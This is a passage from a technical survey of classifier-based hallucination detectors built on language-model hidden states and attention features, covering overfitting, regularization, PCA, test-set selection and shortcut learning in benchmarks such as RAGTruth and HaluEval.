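| 8–10 | Score from an outside detector; answer length relative to the source; word overlap with the source |
| 11–15 | Averages over seven chosen layers; trends across layers; source attention divided by entropy |
| 16–18 | Lowest source attention of any answer token; variation between tokens; whether source attention fades as the answer continues |

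Signal 8 comes from HHEM-2.1, a model that the company Vectara trained to judge whether a text supports a claim, and signals 9 and 10 don't need a reader model either. The system therefore uses more than activations, and its scores don't measure how well the reader's activations would work alone. Running the same classifier with only signals 8 to 10, and again without them, would show how well each group of signals works by itself.

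Singh and colleagues combine four classifiers, including a random forest in which attention to the source and attention entropy accounted for over 88% of feature importance. They take this as evidence that these two signals are the most informative. But both signals have one value per attention head, so they also make up most of the features. With Qwen2.5 0.5B, they supply 672 of 743 features, or 90%, and across the seven readers their share is between 85% and 96%. If every feature were equally useful to the forest, the importance figures would be much like the published ones.

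Singh and colleagues also combined each head's source attention into a single score, giving more weight to heads that separated supported from unsupported training answers. This score's AUROC was 0.43 to 0.52 higher than that of a plain average over heads. Better weighting alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The full detector never scored above 0.84 on RAGTruth, so if this single score did no better, the plain average must have scored below 0.42. Reversing that average would recover part of the gain without any weighting.

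Researchers also disagree about what attention entropy means. Singh and colleagues say that a model spreads its attention over many source tokens when it reads faithfully, and concentrates it on a few tokens when its answer is unsupported. Wang, Liu and colleagues observed the opposite in Llama-2 7B, where attention was more widely spread in hallucinated text. Yet Singh and colleagues' own signal 14 treats low entropy as a good sign when a head attends to the source. Length may partly explain the disagreement, because entropy can be higher when there are more tokens to attend to. Attention spread evenly over 8 tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, while attention spread evenly over 1,024 tokens has 10 bits. A classifier can learn from labelled data whether high or low entropy indicates an unsupported claim, but what it learns may not apply to other texts.

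The layer where source attention best separated supported from unsupported answers varied by task. The table gives each such layer's depth as a percentage of the model's total depth.

| Task | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 71 | 86 | 79 | 81 | 67 |
| Checking single claims | 83 | 50 | 57 | 56 | 43 |
| Summarization | 67 | 32 | 64 | 16 | 45 |
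| Data-to-text writing | 71 | 21 | 43 | 12 | 40 |
| All of RAGTruth | 38 | 18 | 36 | 31 | 29 |

The best layer for question answering was always in the upper third of the model or just below it. Singh and colleagues suggest that source evidence and memorized facts compete in these cases, and that the deeper feed-forward layers determine the outcome. They say the best layer for checking single claims is always earlier, but in Qwen2.5 0.5B it is later. The two Llama models differ greatly on summarization, so neither model family nor size is a reliable guide.

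In four of the five readers, the best layer for RAGTruth as a whole was lower than the best layer for any single task. This may be because attention in the lower layers distinguishes the tasks, which would help on a mixed dataset because the tasks have different base rates. A detector that will handle only summaries should therefore use a layer chosen on summaries. For a detector that will handle several tasks, giving the classifier every layer avoids having to choose one.

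### Choosing between these features and hidden states

Attention and feed-forward features are usually fewer than the numbers in a hidden state. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 lookback ratios, compared with 4,096 numbers in a single hidden state. Singh and colleagues' detector uses 2,135 features with Llama 3 8B, about half the size of that model's hidden state. A classifier with fewer features is less able to memorize its training data.

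Attention features are also easier to inspect. If a detector flags a sentence in the ultrasound answer, a developer can look up which source chunk each head attended to and where attention to the source was lowest. A hidden-state probe doesn't provide comparable information. This can help find bugs, such as heads that attend to the instructions, but a low score doesn't explain why the generator made a mistake.

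The main disadvantage of these features is that they depend on source length. Some of Singh and colleagues' signals reverse direction on longer sources. Training examples should therefore have sources about as long as those in the application. Hidden states may also change with length, but they don't divide a fixed amount of attention among a varying number of tokens.

Attention features can also be hard to obtain. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't return the attention weights, and some models limit attention in certain layers to a window of recent tokens, which may exclude the source. ECS and PKS are slow to compute.

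The evidence that attention features are more accurate is weak. Chuang et al. and Matys et al. both took hidden states from the upper layers, although Rathmayr et al. got their best results on RAGTruth from the middle layers. The first two studies also used activations from the model that wrote the answers, so their comparisons may not apply to a separate model that reads the answers.

Averaged hidden states from a middle layer are a simpler choice for a first detector than attention features. If the software returns attention weights, the same forward pass can provide lookback ratios or AggTruth sums. These are worth adding if they improve results on validation answers from unseen sources, especially if those sources vary in length as much as the application's will.

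## Choosing a classifier and preventing overfitting

All of these feature sets give the classifier hundreds or thousands of numbers per answer, and developers rarely have many more labelled answers than that. The classifier can then overfit, which means it learns accidental patterns in the training examples along with the real difference between supported and unsupported answers. An overfitted detector performs very well on its training data but worse on new answers.

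Overfitting happens easily because a linear classifier with d features can fit any labels on d + 1 examples, unless the examples all lie on one hyperplane. With 4,096 features and 250 labelled answers, logistic regression could get a perfect training score even if the labels were shuffled.

### How each classifier handles correlated features

Features from one reader model overlap a good deal, and logistic regression handles this poorly. If two attention heads always have almost the same lookback ratio, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give nearly the same sum as weights of 100 and −99. But the second pair also magnifies the tiny difference between the two ratios about a hundredfold, so it gets a better training score if that difference happens to match a few training labels.

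Most programs limit this with L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the first pair and 100² + 99² = 19,801 for the second. In the widely used library scikit-learn, the penalty is controlled by the setting C, which defaults to 1.0, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute size of each weight, which sets many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. *HalluSAE* describes an L1 classifier with 100 features and 1,260 training examples.

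Like regularized logistic regression, a support vector machine penalizes large weights, so it handles correlated features about as well. With a nonlinear kernel, it can use combinations of features, but it can also overfit by bending its boundary around individual training examples.

Decision trees compare one feature at a time with a threshold, so correlated features do them little harm. A path through a tree of depth 5 uses at most five features. A random forest limits overfitting by averaging many trees. Gradient boosting is more likely to overfit because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and with enough trees it will fit even the mislabelled examples. Developers limit this by using fewer or shallower trees, lowering the learning rate (the share of each correction that the program applies), or stopping when the validation score stops improving.

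Linear classifiers suit hidden states better than trees do, because the signal is spread thinly over many numbers. A linear classifier can combine hundreds of weak signals in a weighted sum, which a shallow tree can't do. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of correct and incorrect answers. Probes that used only 100 randomly chosen numbers from the hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.840. When they picked the 20 most useful numbers separately in each of five training folds, only four numbers appeared in all five lists.

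Dubanowska and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on Llama-2 7B's RAGTruth answers. The figures again appear to be balanced accuracy.

| Classifier | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.699 |

The forest remained competitive on questions and summaries but performed close to chance on data-to-text writing. About 86% of the language model's data-to-text answers contain an unsupported claim, so the forest may have learned to flag nearly all of them.

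In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of classifier on hidden states for 113 tasks, such as identifying a headline's topic or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each classifier up to 1,024 examples and tried ten settings for each. Logistic regression had the best test score more often than nearest neighbours, XGBoost, a small neural network or a regression on principal components. Few of these tasks resemble checking an answer against a source, but the classifiers take the same kind of input.

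Neural networks can draw curved boundaries, but this doesn't seem to improve detection much. A small network's AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine of Lee and colleagues' comparisons. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports differences of at most 0.01 in 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### Four classifiers on the same features

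Tan and colleagues compared four classifiers on InterpDetect's context and knowledge scores, which give 476 features, fewer than a hidden state has. They first standardised the features and removed any that were constant or duplicated. They then grouped features with a correlation above 0.9 and kept one from each group, which left 341. This filter used a small random forest, presumably to decide which feature in each group best predicted the label. A filter that uses the labels must be fitted only on the training examples.

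The filter compares features in pairs, so it can't detect a feature that is nearly a sum of several others. The remaining 341 features may still overlap considerably.

Tan and colleagues limited tree depth to 5 in both tree methods and left the methods' other settings at the defaults. The table shows how well each classifier labelled individual sentences.

| Classifier | Training F1 | Validation F1 | Gap | Validation precision | Validation recall |
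|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.054 | 0.748 | 0.711 |
| Support vector machine | 0.818 | 0.766 | 0.052 | 0.790 | 0.743 |
| Random forest | 0.780 | 0.736 | 0.044 | 0.749 | 0.723 |
| XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.247 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

XGBoost memorised the training set. Judging by its precision and recall, it misclassified only about 15 of roughly 7,000 training sentences. Other models labelled these sentences, so some of the labels are almost certainly wrong, and XGBoost must have learned many of those mistakes too. By default it builds 100 trees, which at depth 5 can hold up to 3,200 separate values, compared with 342 for the logistic regression. Its default learning rate of 0.3 is three times the highest that Kantamneni and colleagues tried.

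XGBoost had a wide gap between its training and validation scores, but it still beat logistic regression and the random forest on validation sentences. Choosing the random forest over XGBoost for its narrow gap would have produced a worse detector. A wide gap is a sign that a classifier has more freedom than it needs and that restraining it might raise its validation score, but it isn't a reason to prefer a classifier that scores lower on new examples. Tan and colleagues chose the support vector machine, which had the highest validation score.

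The differences between the classifiers are small in absolute terms. The published percentages imply that the validation set had 339 unsupported sentences. The support vector machine found 252 of them with 67 false alarms, XGBoost found 250 with 77, the random forest found 245 with 82, and logistic regression found 241 with 81. A different random split could easily change their ranking.

The figure of 339 also suggests that Tan and colleagues split their data by sentence rather than by answer, since it is a tenth of all 3,393 unsupported sentences. Such a split most helps a classifier that memorises, so XGBoost might rank lower if the data were split by source.

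### Boosting, TabPFN and stacking

Belikova and colleagues tested three classifiers on small training sets. The first was CatBoost, another gradient boosting program. The second was TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to handle small tables of data. It takes the labelled examples and a new example together as input and predicts the new example's label, without fitting any weights to the task. The third was an attention-pooling probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state instead of weighting them all equally. The table shows AUROC.

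| Classifier | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.716 | 0.820 | 0.814 | 0.783 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| CatBoost | 0.683 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.765 |
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.678 | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.746 |

Each of the top three classifiers came first on one dataset. TabPFN's average lead of 0.010 over logistic regression comes almost entirely from EManual, and logistic regression did slightly better than TabPFN when Gemma 2 9B was the reader. TabPFN is reasonable to try with a few hundred examples, but the version tested accepts at most 500 features, so hidden states need to be compressed first.

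Singh and colleagues stacked four base classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost and scikit-learn's gradient boosting. A final logistic regression, with a fairly strong penalty (C = 0.1), learns how much weight to give each one. It must learn this from predictions on examples that the base classifiers weren't trained on, which Singh and colleagues obtained with three-fold cross-validation. Otherwise, a classifier like Tan and colleagues' XGBoost, which was right about nearly every training example, would get almost all the weight.

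Singh and colleagues give results only for the whole ensemble, so it isn't clear whether stacking beat its best member. The training data did matter, since the ensemble trained only on RAGTruth did better on RAGTruth than the general one. They also report that it won 35 of 36 comparisons by reader and generator and tied the other. That count means little, because the generator groups are synthetic, and seven readers and six groups should make 42 comparisons, not 36.

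The case for gradient boosting is stronger with attention features than with hidden states. *CodeTD* (2026), which uses attention features to detect errors in generated code, compared XGBoost with logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. XGBoost performed well on average without tuning, although the other three had been tuned to some extent. The paper concluded that the features mattered more than the classifier, and the results above mostly support this. The best and worst classifiers differed by 0.037 in both Tan and colleagues' and Belikova and colleagues' results, though one study measured F1 and the other AUROC.

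### Linear models overfit too

Even a simple classifier can overfit. Rathmayr and colleagues first trained logistic regression on all the numbers in the averaged hidden state, with C at its default of 1.0. With Qwen2.5 14B as the reader, AUROC was 0.9995 on the 15,090 training answers and 0.801 on the test set. Across the four readers, the gap between training and test AUROC ranged from 0.087 to 0.202.

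They then compressed the hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the training vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. The classifier receives only each answer's position along the first few directions. The table shows test AUROC.

| Features | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
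| Full hidden state | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| 256 components | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.881 |
| 512 components | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| 1,024 components | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.882 |

With 512 components, the gap between training and test shrank to between 0.009 and 0.013. The number of components hardly mattered, since varying it from 256 to 1,024 changed AUROC by at most 0.007.

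Overfitting also reversed the ranking of the Qwen readers. With full hidden states, the 3B model did best and the 14B model worst, but after compression the 14B model did best. The 14B model's hidden states have 5,120 numbers, compared with 2,048 for the 3B model, so its classifier could memorise the training data much more easily. A developer who compared the readers without controlling for overfitting would have concluded that smaller models make better detectors.

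Rathmayr and colleagues also reduced overfitting without compressing the hidden state, by choosing among 11 penalty strengths using only the training data. Test AUROC rose to between 0.886 and 0.900, 0.006 to 0.010 above the 512-component PCA version for each reader. The comparison slightly favored PCA, because they had used the test set to choose 512 components. They still kept PCA in their released detector because they had decided before the experiment to switch only for a gain of more than 0.015, and because PCA at the default C needs no search over penalty strengths.

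Lee and colleagues saw the same effect of the penalty. Averaged over three models and three datasets, a probe on the best layer scored 0.935 with C at 1.0 and 0.957 with C at 0.001. Some published comparisons of logistic regression with neural networks and other elaborate detectors may therefore use a badly tuned logistic regression. The default C of 1.0 is common. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, describes a detector that trains a logistic regression for every attention head and layer, all with C at 1.0.

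### Why the two remedies are interchangeable

PCA and the L2 penalty both limit the classifier's use of directions in which the training vectors hardly vary. With thousands of these directions, some will match the training labels by chance. The classifier needs very large weights to use such a direction, just as it needed weights of 100 and −99 to use the difference between two similar heads.

PCA drops the low-variance directions altogether. The penalty keeps them but shrinks their influence. In linear regression, if λ is the variance of the training data along a direction, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight for that direction by:

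λ / (λ + k)

Here k increases with the strength of the penalty and decreases as the number of training examples grows. The rule also holds roughly for logistic regression. With 15,090 examples, k is about 0.0003 when C is 1.0 and about 0.3 when C is 0.001. The table shows the share of each weight that would remain after the penalty is applied, for three illustrative directions in standardised data, where the average variance is 1.

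| Variance along the direction | C = 1.0 | C = 0.001 | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.99 | keeps it |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | keeps it |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.09 | drops it |

With this many examples, the penalty has almost no effect at the default C, which explains why the full-width probes overfitted. Setting C to 0.001 affects the three directions much as PCA does. Once PCA has removed the weak directions, the penalty has little left to shrink, which is consistent with Rathmayr and colleagues' finding that C barely affected the 512-component version.

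Because k depends on the number of examples, the best C does too. A value of C that works for 250 answers will usually give too weak a penalty for 15,000 if the developer wants the same shrinkage, so it makes sense to tune C again after collecting more data. A strong penalty also pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. When Rathmayr and colleagues combined the tuned 14B probe with the text-only detector LettuceDetect, F1 at an unchanged threshold fell by 0.011, though AUROC didn't fall.

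Unlike the penalty, PCA can discard a direction that varies little but strongly predicts whether a claim is supported, because it chooses directions by variance and ignores the labels. In Lee and colleagues' data, the direction from the average correct answer to the average incorrect one accounted for under 3% of the variance. On TruthfulQA, a probe on the top five PCA-style components scored 0.795, while one on five components from partial least squares, which picks directions by how strongly they vary with the label, scored 0.926.

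Keeping 512 components leaves plenty of room for such directions, but 30 may be too few. Belikova and colleagues reduced each type of feature to 30 components because they had so few examples. For logistic regression on lookback ratios, this raised AUROC on EManual from 0.661 to 0.687 but lowered it on RAGTruth questions from 0.783 to 0.729. Reducing the number of features helps more when the training set is smaller. Lee and colleagues found that partial least squares with three components beat logistic regression on the full set of features when they had 200 examples or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more.

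PCA doesn't make the finished detector noticeably faster. Standardising, projecting and weighting are linear steps, so a program can merge them into one weight per hidden-state number. Applying those weights takes under half a millisecond in Rathmayr and colleagues' detector, while the reader's forward pass takes at least 60 milliseconds. On the different task of detecting machine-written text, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports nearly identical results with 100 components and with all of them, and describes PCA as a way to save memory and computation in training.

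### Overfitting by choosing on the test set

A developer can overfit the test set without training on it, by trying many set-ups and keeping the one with the best test score. Test scores depend partly on chance, so the best of many is usually higher than the same set-up would get on new data.

The effect is larger when the scores are noisier. For Rathmayr and colleagues' 14B probe, the 95% confidence interval was 0.881 to 0.907, so the standard error was about 0.007. If a developer tested 20 equally good set-ups with independent errors, the best would score about 0.012 too high on average. In practice, every set-up is scored on the same test answers, so the errors are far from independent and the real effect is smaller.

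Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they scored about 944 configurations on RAGTruth's test set. Their best result, an AUROC of 0.924, comes from a weighted average of the 14B probe's score and LettuceDetect's. To estimate how much choosing the best configuration on the test set had raised their scores, they took the 84 combinations of four readers and 21 weights, chose the best on a random half of the test set and scored it on the other half. Over 400 repeats, the winning score was too high by 0.002 in AUROC and 0.007 in F1.

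That is reassuring, but the 84 are a small part of the 944, and most are near copies of each other with slightly different weights. The estimate leaves out some choices, such as the use of 512 components, whose effect they put at no more than 0.007. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, so that choice adds nothing.

F1 is easier to inflate than AUROC. Reducing LettuceDetect's weight from 0.50 to 0.45 raised AUROC by only 0.0004 but F1 from 0.804 to 0.820. F1 rose more because the change shifted all the scores relative to a fixed threshold. Choosing the threshold on the test set would inflate F1 further, so Rathmayr and colleagues report F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

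Choosing the method with the highest score is also risky because that score may be wrong. The highest AUROC in their records was 0.925, for multiplying the two scores together. When they recalculated it from the stored predictions, they got 0.868, and they reported the weighted average instead.

Selection is harder to detect in other papers. Belikova and colleagues report averages for TabPFN, logistic regression and CatBoost that are higher than any single feature set achieves in their detailed results, while the attention-pooling probe's average matches its detailed results. This suggests that they took the best feature set for each classifier and reader, which couldn't raise the probe's average because it had only one version. They don't say which data they used to choose. Tan and colleagues set the thresholds of two commercial tools to maximise F1, apparently on the same answers they used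 to report results, which would have favoured those tools over their own detector.

The solution is to make every choice by cross-validation within the training data. If there are too few answers for a separate test set, nested cross-validation can replace it. An outer loop holds out one part of the data for scoring, and an inner loop uses the rest to choose the layer, the features and C. When Lee and colleagues switched to a stricter nested procedure, AUROC dropped by at most 0.010.

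Cross-validation matters most with small datasets. Suppose a developer has 250 labelled answers, 29% of them unsupported, and sets aside 50 for validation. About 15 of those 50 are unsupported, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.075. Most differences between layers are smaller than that, so the choice of layer would be close to random. Cross-validation scores all 250 answers, which cuts the standard error to about 0.034.

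Another option is to use a fixed layer or combine several, instead of searching for the single best one. Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.941 with the middle layer, compared with 0.952 with the best layer in each case. They got 0.954 by training a separate probe on each of the five best layers, chosen by cross-validation, and averaging the predictions.

### A default recipe

For a first detector, the evidence favours averaged hidden states from a middle layer and a logistic regression with a tuned penalty.

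1. Split the answers by source and put the test set away.
2. Divide the training answers into five folds, again keeping each source together. Fit every step that learns from data, including standardisation and any feature selection, separately within each fold.
3. Try values of C from 0.0001 to 1, each ten times the last, and keep the one with the best average AUROC. Weight the two classes equally if unsupported answers are rare. With several thousand answers, 512 principal components and a C of 1.0 will do nearly as well without a search.
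4. With fewer than about 200 answers, also try TabPFN or partial least squares with a handful of components.
5. If the features come from attention heads, also try a support vector machine and gradient boosting with shallow trees and a learning rate of 0.1 or less. Switch only if one of them wins on most of the folds.
6. Refit the winner on all the training answers and score it on the test set once.

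Hussain and Kantarcioglu tuned C in much the same way, with five folds and four values from 0.001 to 1. If the best value is at either end of the range, the developer should extend the range and search again.

A training AUROC close to 1.0 with a much lower cross-validation score means the penalty is too weak or the trees are too deep. If a stronger penalty doesn't help, the detector probably needs more examples or better features. Other signs of the same problem are larger reader models doing worse than smaller ones from the same family and scores that vary widely from fold to fold.

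A good way to test the procedure is to shuffle the labels among the answers and rerun every step, including feature selection. AUROC should be about 0.5, and Lee and colleagues got 0.500. A clearly higher score means that some step, such as a correlation filter run on the full dataset, has used labels from the held-out fold. Shuffling won't reveal sources shared between the training and test sets, because it also breaks the link between a source and its labels.

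If the final test score is well below the cross-validation score, the developer may have tried too many set-ups, or the test answers may differ from the training answers. Adjusting the detector until the test score improves would turn the test set into training data, and the developer would then need new labelled answers to find out how well the detector works.

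## Checking that the detector has not learned a shortcut

A test set can give a misleading score even if it shares no sources with the training set. The two sets usually come from the same dataset, so a pattern that happens to link an answer's label to its task, length or wording will appear in both. A classifier that learns this pattern, known as a shortcut, can score well on the test set without comparing any answer with its source.

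Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, borrow an example from image recognition. If every training photo of a cow has grass in it and every photo of a camel has sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand instead of cows from camels. It will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel, and testing it on more photos like those in the training set would never reveal this.

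Even testing a detector on a topic left out of training may not rule out a shortcut. Azaria and Mitchell always tested SAPLMA, their early detector of false statements, this way. But Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that most of the statements followed fixed templates and that random substitutions made some of the false ones absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could do well on an unseen topic just by recognising odd sentences.

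### The data-to-text shortcut

The best-documented shortcut in source checking is in RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues scored ReDeEP, the detector based on attention and feed-forward activity, separately on each RAGTruth task, and trained and tested SAPLMA on the same data. The table shows the AUROC scores.

| Detector and generator | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
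| ReDeEP, Llama-2 7B | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| ReDeEP, Llama-2 13B | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| ReDeEP, Llama 3 8B | 0.597 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.753 |
| SAPLMA, Llama-2 7B | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |

In every row, the score for all tasks combined is higher than the score for any single task. On Llama-2 7B's data-to-text answers, ReDeEP did worse than guessing.

This is because unsupported claims are much more common in some tasks than in others. For Llama-2 7B, 86% of data-to-text answers contain an unsupported claim, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. Its AUROC on the test set was 0.712, while the published scores for the two versions of ReDeEP were 0.733 and 0.746.

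Llama-2 7B wrote 450 of the test answers, 150 for each task. The rule flags 123 of the 226 unsupported answers (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 supported ones (87.9%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of these two rates, here 0.712.

A detector could easily recognise the task, because data-to-text prompts contain a business record in JSON, a format full of braces and field names. A logistic regression on one of Llama-2 7B's hidden states identified these prompts with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. This shows that the hidden state contains information about the task, but not that ReDeEP or any other detector uses it.

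The scores by task are better evidence. Pairing each of those 226 unsupported answers with each of the 224 supported ones gives 50,624 pairs, 73% of which compare answers from different tasks. If the scores in the table's first row all come from the same predictions, ReDeEP ranked about 80% of the cross-task pairs correctly but only 55% of the pairs within a task. The rule ranks 79% and 50% correctly, counting ties as half. Nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent skill on these answers could therefore come from distinguishing between tasks.

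### How pooling raises AUROC

Suppose a test set has 100 answers from task A, 80 of them unsupported, and 100 from task B, 20 of them unsupported. A detector gives every answer from A a random score above 0.5 and every answer from B a random score below 0.5.

| Unsupported answer from | Supported answer from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 |
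| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 6,400 |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The AUROC is 0.50 within each task but 0.80 when the two tasks are pooled. If half the claims in each task were unsupported, pairs with an unsupported claim from the first task and a supported claim from the second would be as common as the reverse, and the pooled AUROC would also be 0.50.

Base rates also differ between generators. In Dubanowska and colleagues' breakdown, the rate for data-to-text answers ranges from 26% for GPT-3.5 to 95% for Llama-2 13B. A rule that ranks each answer only by the base rate for its task and generator would have an AUROC of about 0.84. This estimate uses the published rates for five of RAGTruth's six generators and weights each task-generator group equally.

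That score is as high as the best that Singh and colleagues got on RAGTruth with any of their seven readers. Their detector isn't told which model wrote an answer. It might recognise some generators by their style, though the comparison doesn't show that it does. The comparison does show that 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a pooled RAGTruth score. Singh and colleagues instead measure their progress against ReDeEP's pooled 0.733, which is only 0.021 above the data-to-text rule.

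The probe by Rathmayr and colleagues keeps much more of its performance when tasks or generators are scored separately. With the 14B reader, its AUROC is 0.894 on the pooled test set. It averages 0.859 over the three tasks (0.880 for data-to-text writing, 0.858 for questions and 0.838 for summaries) and 0.857 over the six generators, so pooling adds about 0.035.

Some of the remaining performance could come from base rates, because each task score combines six generators and each generator score combines three tasks. It would be better to count only pairs of answers with the same task and generator, then add up the counts across all 18 combinations. Scoring each combination separately would be too noisy. For example, GPT-4's answers to questions have a base rate of about 4%, so 150 test answers would include only around six unsupported ones.

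### Planted errors and text similarity

Wording can also provide a shortcut, especially when the false answers were deliberately generated with a model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested for this with a score that uses no language model. They represented each answer by its word counts, giving rarer words more weight (TF-IDF), and computed the cosine similarity between the reference answer and the false one. This score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

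DRIFT, a detector based on changes between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's planted answers but only 0.62 on answers that a model generated freely. Its developers conclude that most of the higher score came from the way the benchmark was built.

The control is weaker evidence than its score of 0.98 makes it seem, because it uses both the reference and the false answer, and a deployed detector would have only one answer and no reference. It shows that the two differ in wording, but not that a detector could classify one without seeing the other. The published formula also gives one number per pair of answers, and it isn't clear how that becomes a score for each answer. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the same benchmark, so not every probe learns the shortcut.

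DRIFT's drop of 0.34 is more convincing because it involves a real detector. But the drop may be partly due to a harder task, since freely generated answers probably contain subtler errors than planted ones. Its size is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives DRIFT's HaluEval score as 0.91.

These results are a reason to distrust Singh and colleagues' near-perfect HaluEval scores, with AUROCs between 0.997 and 1.000 for all seven reader models. They say the scores are high because swapped names and other details are easy to detect. Their detector takes one candidate answer at a time, so it can't compare the true and false versions as the control does. But its length, word-overlap and text-only detector features need no reader model, and any of them might account for much of its performance on HaluEval, where false answers tend to be longer than correct ones.

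Singh and colleagues say they verified that length and overlap were independent of the label, but their check allowed differences of up to 30 words in length and 0.15 in overlap. A 30-word difference is large when the correct answer may be as short as the name of a highway.

Word overlap is sometimes a valid cue. In HaluEval's highway example, a number that doesn't appear in the source would be a real sign that the claim is unsupported, though the same cue would not catch the ultrasound error. A score of 1.000 on HaluEval therefore shows that its errors are easy to find, but it is weak evidence that the reader's activations measure support.

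### Length

Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim, so a detector that relied on length would do better than chance. But it would also flag long answers with no unsupported claims.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how strong this cue can be when models answer questions without a source. The scores below are each detector's average AUROCs over three sets of questions.

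| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of hidden states across samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning across samples) | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer detected hallucinations as well as Eigenscore did. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely have been measuring length. The labeling probably contributed to the effect, because refusals were counted as hallucinations and a polite refusal is usually longer than a short correct answer.

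Automatic labels can also let a detector use answer length as a shortcut. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, gave failing scores to answers of more than 100 tokens whether or not they were right. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times didn't change the facts in them, but it raised AUROC against ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on one set of questions. A detector can therefore score better against labels based on word overlap by picking out long answers.

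None of these detectors used labelled training data, and the answers had no source to check against. For source checking, Rathmayr and colleagues found that answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on RAGTruth. To see how much their probe depended on length, they divided the test answers into ten groups by length and compared answers only within each group. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its overall performance.

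The drop could be larger for questions, where length alone scored 0.712. Length was close to useless for summaries (0.515) and data-to-text writing (0.482). The ten length groups also mixed the three tasks, so the 0.881 partly reflects the tasks' different base rates.

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann tested SAPLMA-style probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, using negated versions of familiar statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time.

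| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, including the original facts, and 550 negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

The second row is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes often classified a statement and its negation the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that coincides with truth in the training data but not in general. It could be "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". Testing on more statements of the original kind can't distinguish these possibilities.

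*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success under negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers mostly pick up a direction that reverses under negation, while in middle layers the dominant direction works for both affirmative and negated statements. This is another reason to prefer a middle layer to an early one. The difference between early and middle layers doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers (52, 56 and 60 of 60).

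Newer models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. A reader model with this weakness may give the classifier poor features for any claim that contains "not".

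These experiments tested truth rather than support, but a detector trained on RAGTruth could also learn a shortcut based on negation. RAGTruth's annotators labelled a "no" as unsupported when it was based on an empty field in a restaurant's record, so a classifier might learn to flag negative statements about restaurants even when the record supports them.

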